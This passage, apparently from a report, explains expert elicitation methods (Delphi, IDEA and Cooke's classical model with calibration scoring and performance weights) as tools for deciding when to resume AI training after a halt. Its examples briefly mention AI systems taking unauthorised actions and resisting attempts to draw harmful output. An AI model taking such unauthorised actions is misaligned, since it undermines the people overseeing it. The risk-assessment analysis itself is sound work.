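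Defenders replied in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that bad applications did not discredit the method. Joseph Coates saw Delphi as a last resort for problems that nobody could model, and valued it for making participants think harder and question their assumptions. Goldschmidt's point is fair, but supporters still have to show that well-run studies do better. Coates's defence is less useful for a resumption judgment because governments need an estimate they can rely on, though they may also be glad if the experts learn something.

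### Learning, conformity and dropout

Answers can converge without anyone changing their mind if an expert drops out. Suppose expert G in the table quits after round 1 and the other six repeat their answers. The average falls from 1.43% to 0.67%, and training may resume because the most worried expert has left. An auditor can detect this by recalculating the first-round average for only the experts who finished. If that average was also 0.67%, the departure accounts for the whole fall. The organisers could also decide beforehand to keep a departing expert's last answer in the average.

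Conformity is harder to detect, because an expert who gives in to the group and an expert who learns something may both move from 6% to 2%. Dalkey (1967) named three possible causes of convergence: social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information from other people. A control group that answers twice without feedback shows how much comes from rethinking alone. To separate the other two, organisers could show one group only the numbers and another the numbers with reasons. A real panel may be too small to split this way, but researchers could run the comparison beforehand with other specialists from the same field.

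Seed questions, whose true answers are known, offer another way to check whether experts are learning or conforming. They are probably learning if they move towards the median mostly when it is closer to the truth than their own estimates, and probably conforming if they move as readily when it is wrong as when it is right. The panel may still behave differently on the target question, especially if its members know much less about it.

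Organisers can also ask everyone who changes an answer to name the argument or evidence that persuaded them. If F halves an estimate and writes only "closer to the group", an auditor has reason to doubt the change. A good explanation is weaker evidence that the stated reason led to the change, since people can find reasons afterwards.

Dalkey suggested hiding the median so that it would influence people less. Each person would learn only where their answer ranked, for example that it was higher than 90% of the others. This would give them a reason to reconsider but no obvious number to copy.

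### The IDEA protocol

Strict anonymity makes it hard for experts to clear up misunderstandings of a question or of each other. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, mention an attempt to elicit probability distributions with Delphi that suffered considerable delays, possibly for this reason. They favour the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of Delphi that allows discussion.

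The experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then see each other's answers and discuss them, in person or online, while a facilitator encourages them to share evidence and clear up differences in wording. Each expert then gives a second estimate anonymously, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. The facilitator does not seek consensus, and the analyst records the remaining disagreements for the decision-makers. Because the final estimates are anonymous, an expert who loses an argument in the discussion can still keep their original estimate.

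For quantities, such as how many days a system will withstand attempts to draw harmful output from it, IDEA asks four things in order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between the lowest and highest?

Experts give their low and high values first so that they don't settle on a best guess and then build a narrow range around it. They also choose their own level of confidence, so the analyst rescales the ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert gives a low of 20 days, a high of 80 days, a best guess of 40 days and a confidence of 60%. To turn this into a 90% range, the analyst can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 10 to 100 days. This correction is rough, since the expert's uncertainty may not grow in proportion to the confidence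 level.

For the probability of an event, IDEA drops the fourth question and asks for a lowest, highest and best estimate. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds have no clear definition if the event can happen only once, but they think asking for them improves people's best estimates.

Researchers tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants in groups of about ten forecast political, economic and military events, most of which resolved within a year. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which here runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.08, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens.

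Most participants had better average scores after the discussion than before it. But every group had a discussion, so some or all of the improvement might have come from answering twice. Among those who answered at least 20 questions, people who commented more and shared more sources had better scores. This may be because discussion helps, or because keen participants were better forecasters to begin with. The Good Judgment Project, the team that won the tournament, also found that structured discussion improved its forecasts.

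Participants also gave narrower ranges after the discussion, but Hanea and colleagues found little sign that people with narrower ranges were more accurate. If a panel on AI training narrowed its ranges after discussion, governments would have little reason to conclude from that alone that its estimates had improved.

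## Cooke's classical model: scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model uses seed questions to test whether an expert's narrow ranges are justified, and gives more weight to experts who do well. Cooke developed the method at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Its name refers to classical statistics, because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against data. In *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, a manual for the European Commission, Cooke and Goossens (1999) argue that people who distrust one another's experts can still commit to a method before they see its results. Anyone who later rejects the result has to explain what is wrong with the method and why they accepted it.

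### The calibration score

Each expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, and the expert has in effect given each interval a probability:

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Once the analyst knows the true values of the N seeds, the next step is to count what share of them fell into each interval. Call these shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). Relative entropy measures how far s is from p:

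I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄),

where an empty interval adds nothing. The result is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent of one another, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such a mismatch gets by chance. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the expert's:

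calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p)).

Suppose three epidemiologists estimate the percentage of children vaccinated in each of ten districts, a month before the official figures come out. For simplicity, all three give a median of 50 for every district and differ only in how sure they are. Expert A always answers 30, 50 and 70, expert B answers 49, 50 and 51, and expert C answers 35, 50 and 65. The official figures are 22, 34, 41, 45, 49.5, 50.6, 56, 61, 68 and 83.

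For A, one figure falls below 30, four between 30 and 50, four between 50 and 70, and one above 70. So s = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), I is 0.044, 2N × I is 0.89, and the calibration score is about 0.83. For B, the four intervals contain 4, 1, 1 and 4 of the same ten figures. I is 1.36, 2N × I is 27.3, and the calibration score is about 0.000005, which means a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly about once in 200,000 sets of ten questions. For C, the counts are 2, 3, 3 and 2, and the calibration score is about 0.10.

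Experts like B are common. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, examined 33 applications of the method from 2006 to 2015, involving about 320 experts. Nearly three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

The score also detects bias. If all ten true values fall between an expert's median and 95% quantile, none falls outside the expert's range, but the calibration score is only about 0.001 because every median was too low.

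The score does not measure how close the median is to the truth. Cooke left this out because the questions in a study often use different units. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, he asks how anyone would add an error in a count of bacteria to an error in micrograms of nitrogen per litre. The omission can have odd effects, as Hanea and Nane (2021) show in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* by comparing two imaginary experts who give the same ranges for ten seed questions. One of them gets four medians exactly right and scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. An exact hit counts as falling in the interval below the median, so the first expert has too many true values in that interval.

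### The information score

An expert can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also measures how concentrated the answers are compared with a flat distribution over a background range. For each question, this range runs from the lowest to the highest value among the experts' answers and the true value, extended at each end by 10% of the distance between them. If those values run from 20 to 80, the background range is 14 to 86. For percentages, the analyst can use 0 to 100 instead. If the answers span more than about four powers of ten, the analyst uses a distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale.

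Let r₁ to r₄ be the shares of the background range that the expert's four intervals cover. The information score for one question is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

and the expert's overall score is the average over the questions. A's intervals cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the scale from 0 to 100, which gives an information score of 0.55. B scores 3.20 and C 0.79.

An expert who always answered 5, 50 and 95 would give ranges containing all ten vaccination figures and get a calibration score of 0.55. But their information score would be zero, because those answers match the flat background distribution.

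The score depends on how the probability is spread within the range as well as on the range's width. In an example from Hanea and Nane, quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 are about as informative as quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, although their range is three times as wide, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

### The weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. With no cut-off, the three epidemiologists would receive these weights:

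| Expert | Quantiles | True values per interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 85% |
| B | 49, 50, 51 | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 3.20 | 0.00002 | 0.003% |
| C | 35, 50, 65 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 15% |

B's information score is almost six times A's, but A's calibration score is about 160,000 times B's. Narrowing B's ranges further would hardly help, because halving their width adds only about 0.6 to the information score. To match A's product of the two scores, B would need an information score of about 88,000, which would mean halving the ranges about 140,000 times.

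According to Cooke and Goossens, calibration scores in a typical study with five experts and 20 seed questions vary by a factor of about 10,000, while information scores seldom vary by more than a factor of three. Information therefore matters mainly between experts with similar calibration, as Cooke intended.

The analyst can also give each expert a separate weight for each question, using the expert's information score on just that question. Experts can then reduce their own influence on topics they know little about by giving wide ranges. This works only if they can tell which topics those are.

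### Choosing the cut-off

Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn, drops everyone below it, and combines the rest in a linear pool, which is a weighted average of their probability distributions. The pool has its own 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed, so the analyst can score it like another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information.

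In the vaccination example, a cut-off of 0.83 leaves only A, whose calibration and information scores have a product of 0.456. A cut-off of 0.10 keeps A and C. Their pool has 5% and 95% quantiles of about 30.1 and 69.9, so the numbers of true values in the four intervals are still 1, 4, 4 and 1, and the calibration score is still 0.83. The pool is slightly more informative than A alone, so C stays in. Also adding B would change almost nothing.

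Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, rejects searching directly for the weights that give the best pool. On real data, such weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did, so an expert's influence would look haphazard.

The optimised cut-off often excludes most of the panel. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, a single expert received all the weight when analysts used one weight per expert for all questions. They write that this usually happens because adding anyone else would only dilute the best expert's answers. This may be statistically sound, but a government would find it awkward to restart AI training based on one expert's answers.

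Experts with zero weight still affect the result because their answers help set the background range. Hanea and Nane describe a study of melting ice sheets in which only two experts received any weight, but removing one of the zero-weight experts lowered the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. They present this as evidence that such experts are still valuable. It also shows that the pool's score can depend heavily on the background range, which isn't chosen for accuracy.

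Cooke concedes in *Building on Foundations* that such choices do not follow from the laws of probability. He compares the method to a bicycle, whose design obeys Newton's laws but cannot be deduced from them. He wants analysts to vary any arbitrary choice and see whether the answer changes. For a resumption judgment, the organisers would also have to fix those choices before anyone scored the experts on the seed questions.

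### Honesty in the long run

Some scoring rules encourage people to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose forecasters earn points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points for saying so, but 0.6 points for saying 100%. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score only by stating what they believe.

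The product of calibration and information has this property only in the long run, as the number of seeds grows. Suppose an expert states a 90% range but believes it will miss three times in ten. With enough seeds, this expert should expect the mismatch I(s, p) to settle at some value above zero. The analyst multiplies it by 2N, so the total keeps growing and the calibration score falls towards zero, eventually passing below the cut-off. An honest expert expects their calibration score to average about one-half however many seeds there are. Cooke's proof treats the seeds as independent and assumes that the information score stays within fixed limits, so narrow ranges cannot make up for the lower calibration score.

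According to Cooke, the method needs a cut-off because of this long-run property, but the property does not determine where the cut-off should be. The analyst is therefore free to optimise it.

Ten seed questions are too few to count as the long run. A calibrated expert should miss about once in ten questions, but an expert who misses exactly once scores at most 0.68, while one who misses twice, once on each side, can score 0.83. Narrower ranges also raise the information score, so an expert trying to maximize their score might gain a little by understating their uncertainty.

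The scoring rewards honesty only on the seed questions. An expert who recognises them could answer them honestly, earn a high weight, and then slant the answers to the target questions. Cooke says in the interview that gaming is possible in theory but would be easy to spot. Across all its applications, his team suspected only one expert of letting business interests influence the answers. That is reassuring about the panels he has worked with, but few of their members can have had as much at stake as an AI company's employee deciding whether the company may train its next model.

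### How many seeds are enough

If A's true values fell in the same proportions over more seeds, the calibration score would drop from 0.83 to 0.62 with 20 seeds and to 0.03 with 100. A's ranges miss 20% of the time when they should miss 10% of the time, which is detectable with 100 questions but not with ten. Analysts comparing studies of different sizes therefore keep each expert's shares but use the smaller number of seeds for N in the formula.

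More seeds also widen the gaps between experts' calibration scores. With 10 seeds, A's score is about eight times C's. With 20 seeds and the same proportions, it is about 100 times C's, because C's score falls to 0.006.

When there are few seeds, a single one can strongly affect the experts' scores and weights. If the analyst drops the district where the figure was 83, C's calibration score rises from 0.10 to 0.27 and C's weight from 15% to 35%. Cooke says that changes by a factor of two or three are normal when one seed is removed. The pool's range hardly changes in this example because A and C gave similar answers. If they disagreed sharply on a target question, dropping the district could change the panel's verdict.

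The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation for small samples. With ten seeds, no possible result fits better than A's, so the exact probability of a mismatch at least as large is 1, but the chi-square formula gives 0.83. An expert needs at least 20 seeds to get a score of 1. Hanea and Nane simulated the distribution and found that the curve clearly differed from it at ten seeds but matched it closely at 100, which is more seeds than any study could realistically include.

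They advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and not reading much into differences above that level. But the weighting formula uses those differences, so A gets more than five times C's weight even though both score above 0.05. This seems to be a weakness of the method when there are only about ten seed questions.

### What makes a valid seed

General-knowledge questions would be the easiest seeds to write, because the analyst can look up the answers. In *Calibration and information in expert resolution; a classical approach*, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988) tested whether such questions work as seeds. Cooke and Goossens describe what appears to be the same experiment, which compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers were significantly better calibrated and more informative on technical questions, but the two groups did not differ significantly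 on general-knowledge questions.

Colson and Cooke conclude from the 1988 study that experts do no better than other people on questions such as the population of Venice, and that their results on such questions do not predict how well they will do in their own field. One experiment at one institution is weak evidence for a general rule, but the rule is plausible, and seed questions from the experts' own field are safer even if it is wrong.

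Even within a field, good calibration may not carry over from one kind of question to another. Cooke and Goossens cite a study of Dutch weather forecasters over six years, which found them much better calibrated up to 12 hours ahead than for later periods. Seed questions that resolve within weeks might therefore overstate how well calibrated experts are on a target question about the next five years.

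The literature suggests several rules for seeds:

- A specialist should be able to make an educated guess, but should not know the answer or be able to look it up during the session.
- The seeds should call for the same kind of reasoning as the target questions. A test of memory is not enough.
- They should be as independent of one another as possible. If one reporting error inflated the vaccination figures in all ten districts, a well-calibrated expert could miss all ten for a single reason.
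- If the target questions cover several specialities, the seeds should too. Otherwise, the organisers can convene a separate panel for each speciality.
- The seeds should have the same format as the target questions.

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by subject and timing. The best are predictions in the same field as the target question, such as figures due in an official report a month after the interviews. Unpublished past data from the same field, or predictions from a neighbouring one, are reasonable substitutes, and past data from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

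Colson and Cooke describe a study with seeds of the best kind, in which John Rothlisberger and colleagues estimated the damage done in the US Great Lakes by invasive species that had arrived on ships. Nine experts answered 13 seeds about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, and US agencies later published the true values. The 41 target questions asked about the same things in 2025, and about what the values would have been in both years if the species had never arrived. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about 0.000000001, and only two experts received any weight. Their pool scored 0.928, the highest score possible with 13 seeds, though the same seeds had determined the weights. Many of the target questions can never be checked, because nobody can observe the lakes as they would have been without the species. A panel that compared the risk of raising a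 training limit with the risk of keeping it would have the same problem.

The rule about format is a particular obstacle for such a panel. Cooke built the method for quantities that vary continuously, such as a dose or a cost, but "Will an AI system cause a catastrophe before 2036?" has a yes-or-no answer. Hanea and Nane note that event probabilities need a different scoring formula and many more seeds, that few studies have used this version, and that the standard software does not support it. They also warn against mixing the two kinds of question. The organisers could ask for a quantity instead, such as the number of unauthorised actions a system takes per million tasks. They would then need a model to get from that number to the probability of a catastrophe, and the experts might disagree about the model more than about the number.

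Sceptics often object that results on the seeds may not carry over to the target questions. In the interview, Cooke replies by asking whether you would give equal weight on the target questions to an expert who was accurate and informative on the seeds and one who was wildly overconfident. If you would, he says, the seeds have failed in their purpose. His question is a fair test of whether people accept a set of seeds, and the organisers could put it to governments before the panel meets. But only data can show whether performance on the seeds predicts performance on the target questions.

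### Running a study

Cooke and Goossens set out 15 steps for an elicitation, nine of which come before the first interview. Much of the early work is turning the decision-makers' problem into questions about things someone could in principle observe. In one nuclear study, the analysts needed the rates at which radioactive material moves between layers of soil. Nobody can measure those rates directly, so the analysts asked the experts how long half of the material would take to sink below a given depth, then calculated the rates from the answers.

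Finding seed questions is often harder, because the analyst has to know the field well enough to locate data that the experts have not seen. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane now suggest at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions. They also want one or two specialists to try out all the questions beforehand. Those specialists cannot then sit on the panel, which is a problem in a small field.

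A panel typically has about ten experts, who may have to assess as many as 100 quantities. In Cooke's original design, the analyst interviews each expert separately. Cooke once recommended sessions of at most an hour but now allows up to four hours, which he calls gruelling. Some analysts prefer workshops or video calls. If the seeds concern past data, Hanea and Nane want the analyst to be present, at least by video, while the expert answers them. Seeds about the future don't need this supervision because the expert can't look up the answers.

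Experts also need practice with quantiles. An expert estimating a very small percentage may give 0 as the 5% quantile, which would mean a one in 20 chance that the true value is zero or less. Others give the same number for two quantiles. The analyst has to explain the problem and ask again, or alter the answer by a tiny amount and record the change in the audit trail.

Excalibur, a free program that originated at Delft, quickly computes the scores, weights and pools, and recalculates them with each expert or seed question left out. Anyone with the recorded answers can therefore check the result, and this does not require publishing which expert gave which answer. FSANZ, the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, used the method in 2020 and describes an arrangement in which reviewers can reproduce the results although no public document links an expert's name to an answer (FSANZ 2024).

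Skilled analysts are harder to find than software. Asked to name the field's greatest challenge, Cooke answered, "Finding enough qualified analysts." They have to understand the statistics, explain them to the experts and defend the choice of method. The European Food Safety Authority's *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2024) reports on 12 courses run for the agency, only one of which taught people to conduct Cooke's protocol. Governments that wanted to use the method to decide when to end a halt on AI training would probably have to start recruiting analysts and collecting seed questions during the halt.

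## Combining the answers, and whether performance weights help

Suppose five experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%, and governments will let AI training resume only if the combined figure is below 1%. The mean is about 2.4%, so the halt would continue. The median is 0.5% and the geometric mean is about 0.6%, so training would resume under either of those rules. The decision therefore depends on which rule is used, and all three have respectable defenders.

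### Pooling rules

The mean is a linear pool with equal weights. In the general form, each expert gives a probability p and has a weight w, the weights add up to 1, and the combined probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

For a quantity such as a cost, the analyst takes the same weighted mean of the experts' whole distributions. This is like choosing one expert at random, with the weights as probabilities, and trusting that expert's distribution. The mean therefore makes sense if any of the five might be the one who understands the problem.

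The median stays the same however extreme the highest answer is. This limits the influence of an eccentric expert, but equally of one who has noticed a danger the others missed.

To calculate the geometric mean, the analyst multiplies the n answers together and takes the nth root. This rule compares answers by ratio, so the step from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as the step from 5% to 10%. Strictly, the analyst should also pool the probabilities of no catastrophe this way and rescale the two results to add up to 100%, but here that only changes 0.63% to 0.64%. With the rescaled version, if new evidence doubles every expert's odds of a catastrophe, updating before pooling gives the same answer as updating after. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 4.4% and pooling first gives 4.6%. But if one expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other four think, which an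 expert with a stake in the decision could exploit.

Unequal weights can also change the decision. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, quote US guidance on earthquake hazards at nuclear plants. Under that guidance, an analyst might give an outlier on a panel of five a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 to represent the whole expert community. If the other four share the rest equally, the pooled estimate falls to 0.55% and training resumes.

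| Rule | Combined risk | If the highest answer were 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.36% | 12.36% |
| Mean, with a weight of 1/100 for the highest answer | 0.55% | 1.05% |
| Geometric mean | 0.63% | 0.90% |
| Median | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Cooke and Goossens think the 1/100 weight suits a census, which describes what a field thinks. An analyst seeking political consensus would instead include equal numbers of experts from each interest group and weight them equally. Cooke and Goossens prefer what they call rational consensus, in which the parties commit to a method before seeing its result and the experts' weights depend on tested performance. Governments would need to decide which of the three they want, because an accurate summary of opinion may still estimate the risk poorly.

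For a possible catastrophe, the mean seems the best default because a minority's high estimate counts in full. Governments that want more caution should lower the risk threshold rather than look for a more pessimistic pooling rule, because that change is visible to everyone.

### Averaging quantiles

When experts give quantiles, an analyst can average the 5% quantiles, the medians and the 95% quantiles separately. This is easy, and many people do it without realising that it differs from a linear pool. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the true value. The linear pool's range is about 0 to 11.

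Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues recommended quantile averaging in 2013 because it concentrates the result around the median, and they thought combined distributions were often too wide. But it performed badly in the 33 professional studies that Colson and Cooke analysed. Its calibration score fell below 0.05 in 18 of them, compared with only one for the equal-weighted linear pool. Another option is to take the median of the experts' quantiles, but according to Stephen Hora and colleagues this works well only when the experts are well calibrated and independent.

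Pooling whole distributions also helps if the decision-maker only wants a best estimate. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, and the true number was 200. The medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200, with or without performance weights.

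Across 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as the median of an equal-weighted pool, and 1.65 times as large as the median of a performance-weighted pool. They call the second figure a 65% improvement, although the error fell by about 39%. Most of that reduction came from pooling the experts' distributions instead of averaging their medians. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, and the comparison seems to use the same questions that set the weights.

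### The evidence from 33 studies

The main evidence on performance weighting comes from Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They used the same 33 studies, which clients such as the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security had paid for. The panels had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions.

The case for performance weights starts from the fact that most of these experts were poorly calibrated (233 of the 320 scored below 0.05 by Colson and Cooke's count, 227 by another), so equal weighting gives the poorly calibrated ones most of the influence. But their errors may partly cancel out, and the equal-weighted pools were usually much better calibrated than the typical member.

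Performance weighting almost always scores better on the seed questions used to set the weights. With separate weights for each question, the performance-weighted pool had the better calibration score in 26 of the 33 studies, the better information score in 32, and the better product of the two in 31. These in-sample results are weak evidence, because the analyst chose the cut-off for excluding experts to maximise the pool's score on those same questions.

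A fair test would compare the two pools on the target questions, but their true answers rarely become available. Colson and Cooke write that researchers later observed them in only two of 45 older studies and in none of the 33. Cross-validation is a substitute in which the analyst uses some of the seeds (the training set) to set the weights and scores both pools on the rest (the test set).

When a study has ten seed questions, Colson and Cooke use eight to set the performance weights and two to test them, then average the scores over all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Their out-of-sample index is the performance-weighted pool's average combined score divided by the equal-weighted pool's, so a value above 1 favours performance weighting. The index was above 1 in 26 of the 33 studies. The in-sample comparison also gave 26, but this is a coincidence, since that figure counts better calibration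 scores. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of at least 26 studies favouring performance weighting would be about 0.001.

The performance-weighted pool's combined score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weighted pool's on the seed questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times out of sample. That ratio ranged from 0.44 in a study of surgical procedures to 7.5 in a study of flight crew errors.

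In the Great Lakes study of invasive species, performance weights had a large advantage in sample, with a combined score of 0.19 against 0.01 for equal weights. Out of sample, the advantage almost disappeared, with an index of 1.02.

Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts, and 42 of the studies had an index above 1. If the results for the first 33 were unchanged, performance weighting did better in all 16 added studies.

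The gain from performance weighting came from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, the performance-weighted pools averaged 0.43 for out-of-sample calibration, against 0.54 for the equal-weighted pools, but they were considerably more informative. Neither calibration score is bad, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. But a government that fears overconfidence more than vagueness could reasonably choose equal weights.

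### Limits of cross-validation

Two test questions are too few to judge reliably whether a pool is well calibrated. A pool whose 90% ranges contain the truth nine times in ten will capture both answers 81% of the time, but one whose ranges contain it only seven times in ten will still do so 49% of the time. Averaging over 45 splits helps less than it might seem to, because they all reuse the same ten answers.

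Holding out more seeds makes the test stronger but leaves fewer for setting the weights, which then become unstable. Colson and Cooke chose to train on 80% of the seeds as a compromise. Their reasons are sensible, but they proposed the figure in the same paper as the results, and no other training size they tried gave more wins. When they averaged over all training sizes, performance weighting won in 23 studies instead of 26. The 16 added studies are reassuring because they were not in the data when Colson and Cooke chose 80%.

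Even when 80% of the seeds are used for training, the weights can depend heavily on which seeds are chosen. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 seeds for training. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these training sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the choice. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot validate any particular weights. A panel on AI training would have to rely on one specific set of weights. In the example with five experts, the linear pool stays below 1% only if the most worried expert's weight is below about 6%, so a few seeds could decide the verdict.

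### Clemen's test and Cooke's reply

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, the decision analyst Clemen (2008) tested performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to performance weighting would occur about one time in five.

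Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's numbers and agreed with them. He objected to the test, however, because removing a seed question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly and lowers the weight of those who answered it well. The pool therefore does worst on the question it must predict.

Colson and Cooke illustrate this with ten coin tosses, five heads and five tails. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. They perform equally well, so they get equal weight and the pool gives heads 0.5. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the pool gives only 0.32 to tails, the outcome it is then tested on. Removing a head likewise lowers the pool's probability of heads to 0.32. Holding out two tosses instead of one weakens the effect only a little, so Colson and Cooke's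 own index may also be slightly biased against performance weighting.

Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of more than 20 wins. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.005. The two halves of a study also share the same experts, so the comparisons are not independent. Counted by study, the results still favour performance weighting, though less decisively. It did better on both halves of nine studies, worse on both halves of two, and better on only one half of the other two.

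Other researchers got mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, who also removed one seed at a time, found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ greatly from the published ones, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45 of them.

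Performance weighting probably has a modest advantage on new questions of the same kind. Much of the evidence comes from the method's inventor and his co-authors, but they have published the data, so critics can test the claim.

### Do the scores measure expertise?

In 2015, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that weighting experts unequally was unlikely to bring significant benefits, mainly because it is hard to build a reliable and valid measure of what an expert knows about a subject. They wanted controlled experiments to settle the question.

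Cooke and colleagues tested one version of this doubt, that experts' scores differ only by luck. They scrambled each panel by randomly reassigning its answers to artificial experts. For a panel of 15, they created the first artificial expert by picking one of the 15 answers to the first seed at random, then one of the answers to the second, and so on. They made 14 more from the remaining answers. If the real experts differed only by luck, the scrambled panels should look much like the real ones.

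They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. By luck alone, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the scrambled averages in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty. It only partly answers Bolger and Rowe, because experts who consistently gave narrow ranges would produce the same pattern regardless of what they knew about the subject. Cooke and colleagues also conclude that equal weighting cannot be as good as performance weighting. But even if experts differ in skill, the analyst may have too few seed questions to measure the differences well, and errors in the weights may then reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. Economic forecasters have often found that simple averages do as well as averages weighted by past accuracy.

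Colson and Cooke report that weighting experts by how they rank one another has gone badly in the few studies that tried it, even though experts know one another's work and asking them would be simpler than testing them. Mark Burgman and colleagues reviewed six panels and found that experts' rankings of one another matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance on questions with known answers. In a few panels, the experts whom colleagues ranked highest tended to score worse. Weights based on citations have not done well either.

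If AI researchers are similar, choosing the most famous ones and deferring to them would be a poor substitute for testing.

### Few seeds and high costs

Most studies have about ten seeds, so critics have reason to distrust the weights. Colson and Cooke found almost no correlation (0.01) between the number of seeds in a study and its out-of-sample performance. Few of their studies had more than 16 seeds, so we can infer little about how weights based on 50 would perform.

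The best expert's calibration score mattered more, with a correlation of 0.50. The index was typically 1.54 in studies whose best expert scored above 0.05, and 1.14 in the others. Weighting can do little for a panel without any good experts, and in about a fifth of the 33 panels no expert scored above 0.05.

Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst might use equal weights if performance weights do better only on the calibration questions used to set them. The organisers of a readiness determination could pre-register that rule and the number of calibration questions in the training set, and publish both the equal-weighted and the performance-weighted answers.

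In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues examined whether performance weighting is worth the extra work. They split 58 experts into eight groups and asked them 13 questions about future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The typical group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 or 0.60 with the two optimised versions of performance weighting. Calibration was no better, and all of the improvement came from narrower ranges. In some groups, the weighted best estimates were less accurate than those of the median individual. The weights were tested on the same questions used to set them, so the results probably overstate the benefit of performance weighting, and Hemming and colleagues stress that improvement is not guaranteed.

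They also had trouble writing questions whose answers would arrive within three to six months, although scientists monitor the reef closely. Cooke and colleagues reply that most of the work in any elicitation goes into writing clear questions, which the analyst should do anyway. Once the questions are clear, suitable seed questions are easier to find. Expense is a weak objection for a decision about restarting AI training, since even an expensive study would cost little compared with the harm from restarting too early or too late. A shortage of good seed questions would be harder to overcome.

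### From seeds to targets

Cross-validation shows how well performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. The target questions may be of a different kind, and researchers have so rarely observed their answers that whether seed performance predicts target performance has hardly been tested. Hemming and colleagues ask how far the seeds can be from the targets before the scores stop being useful.

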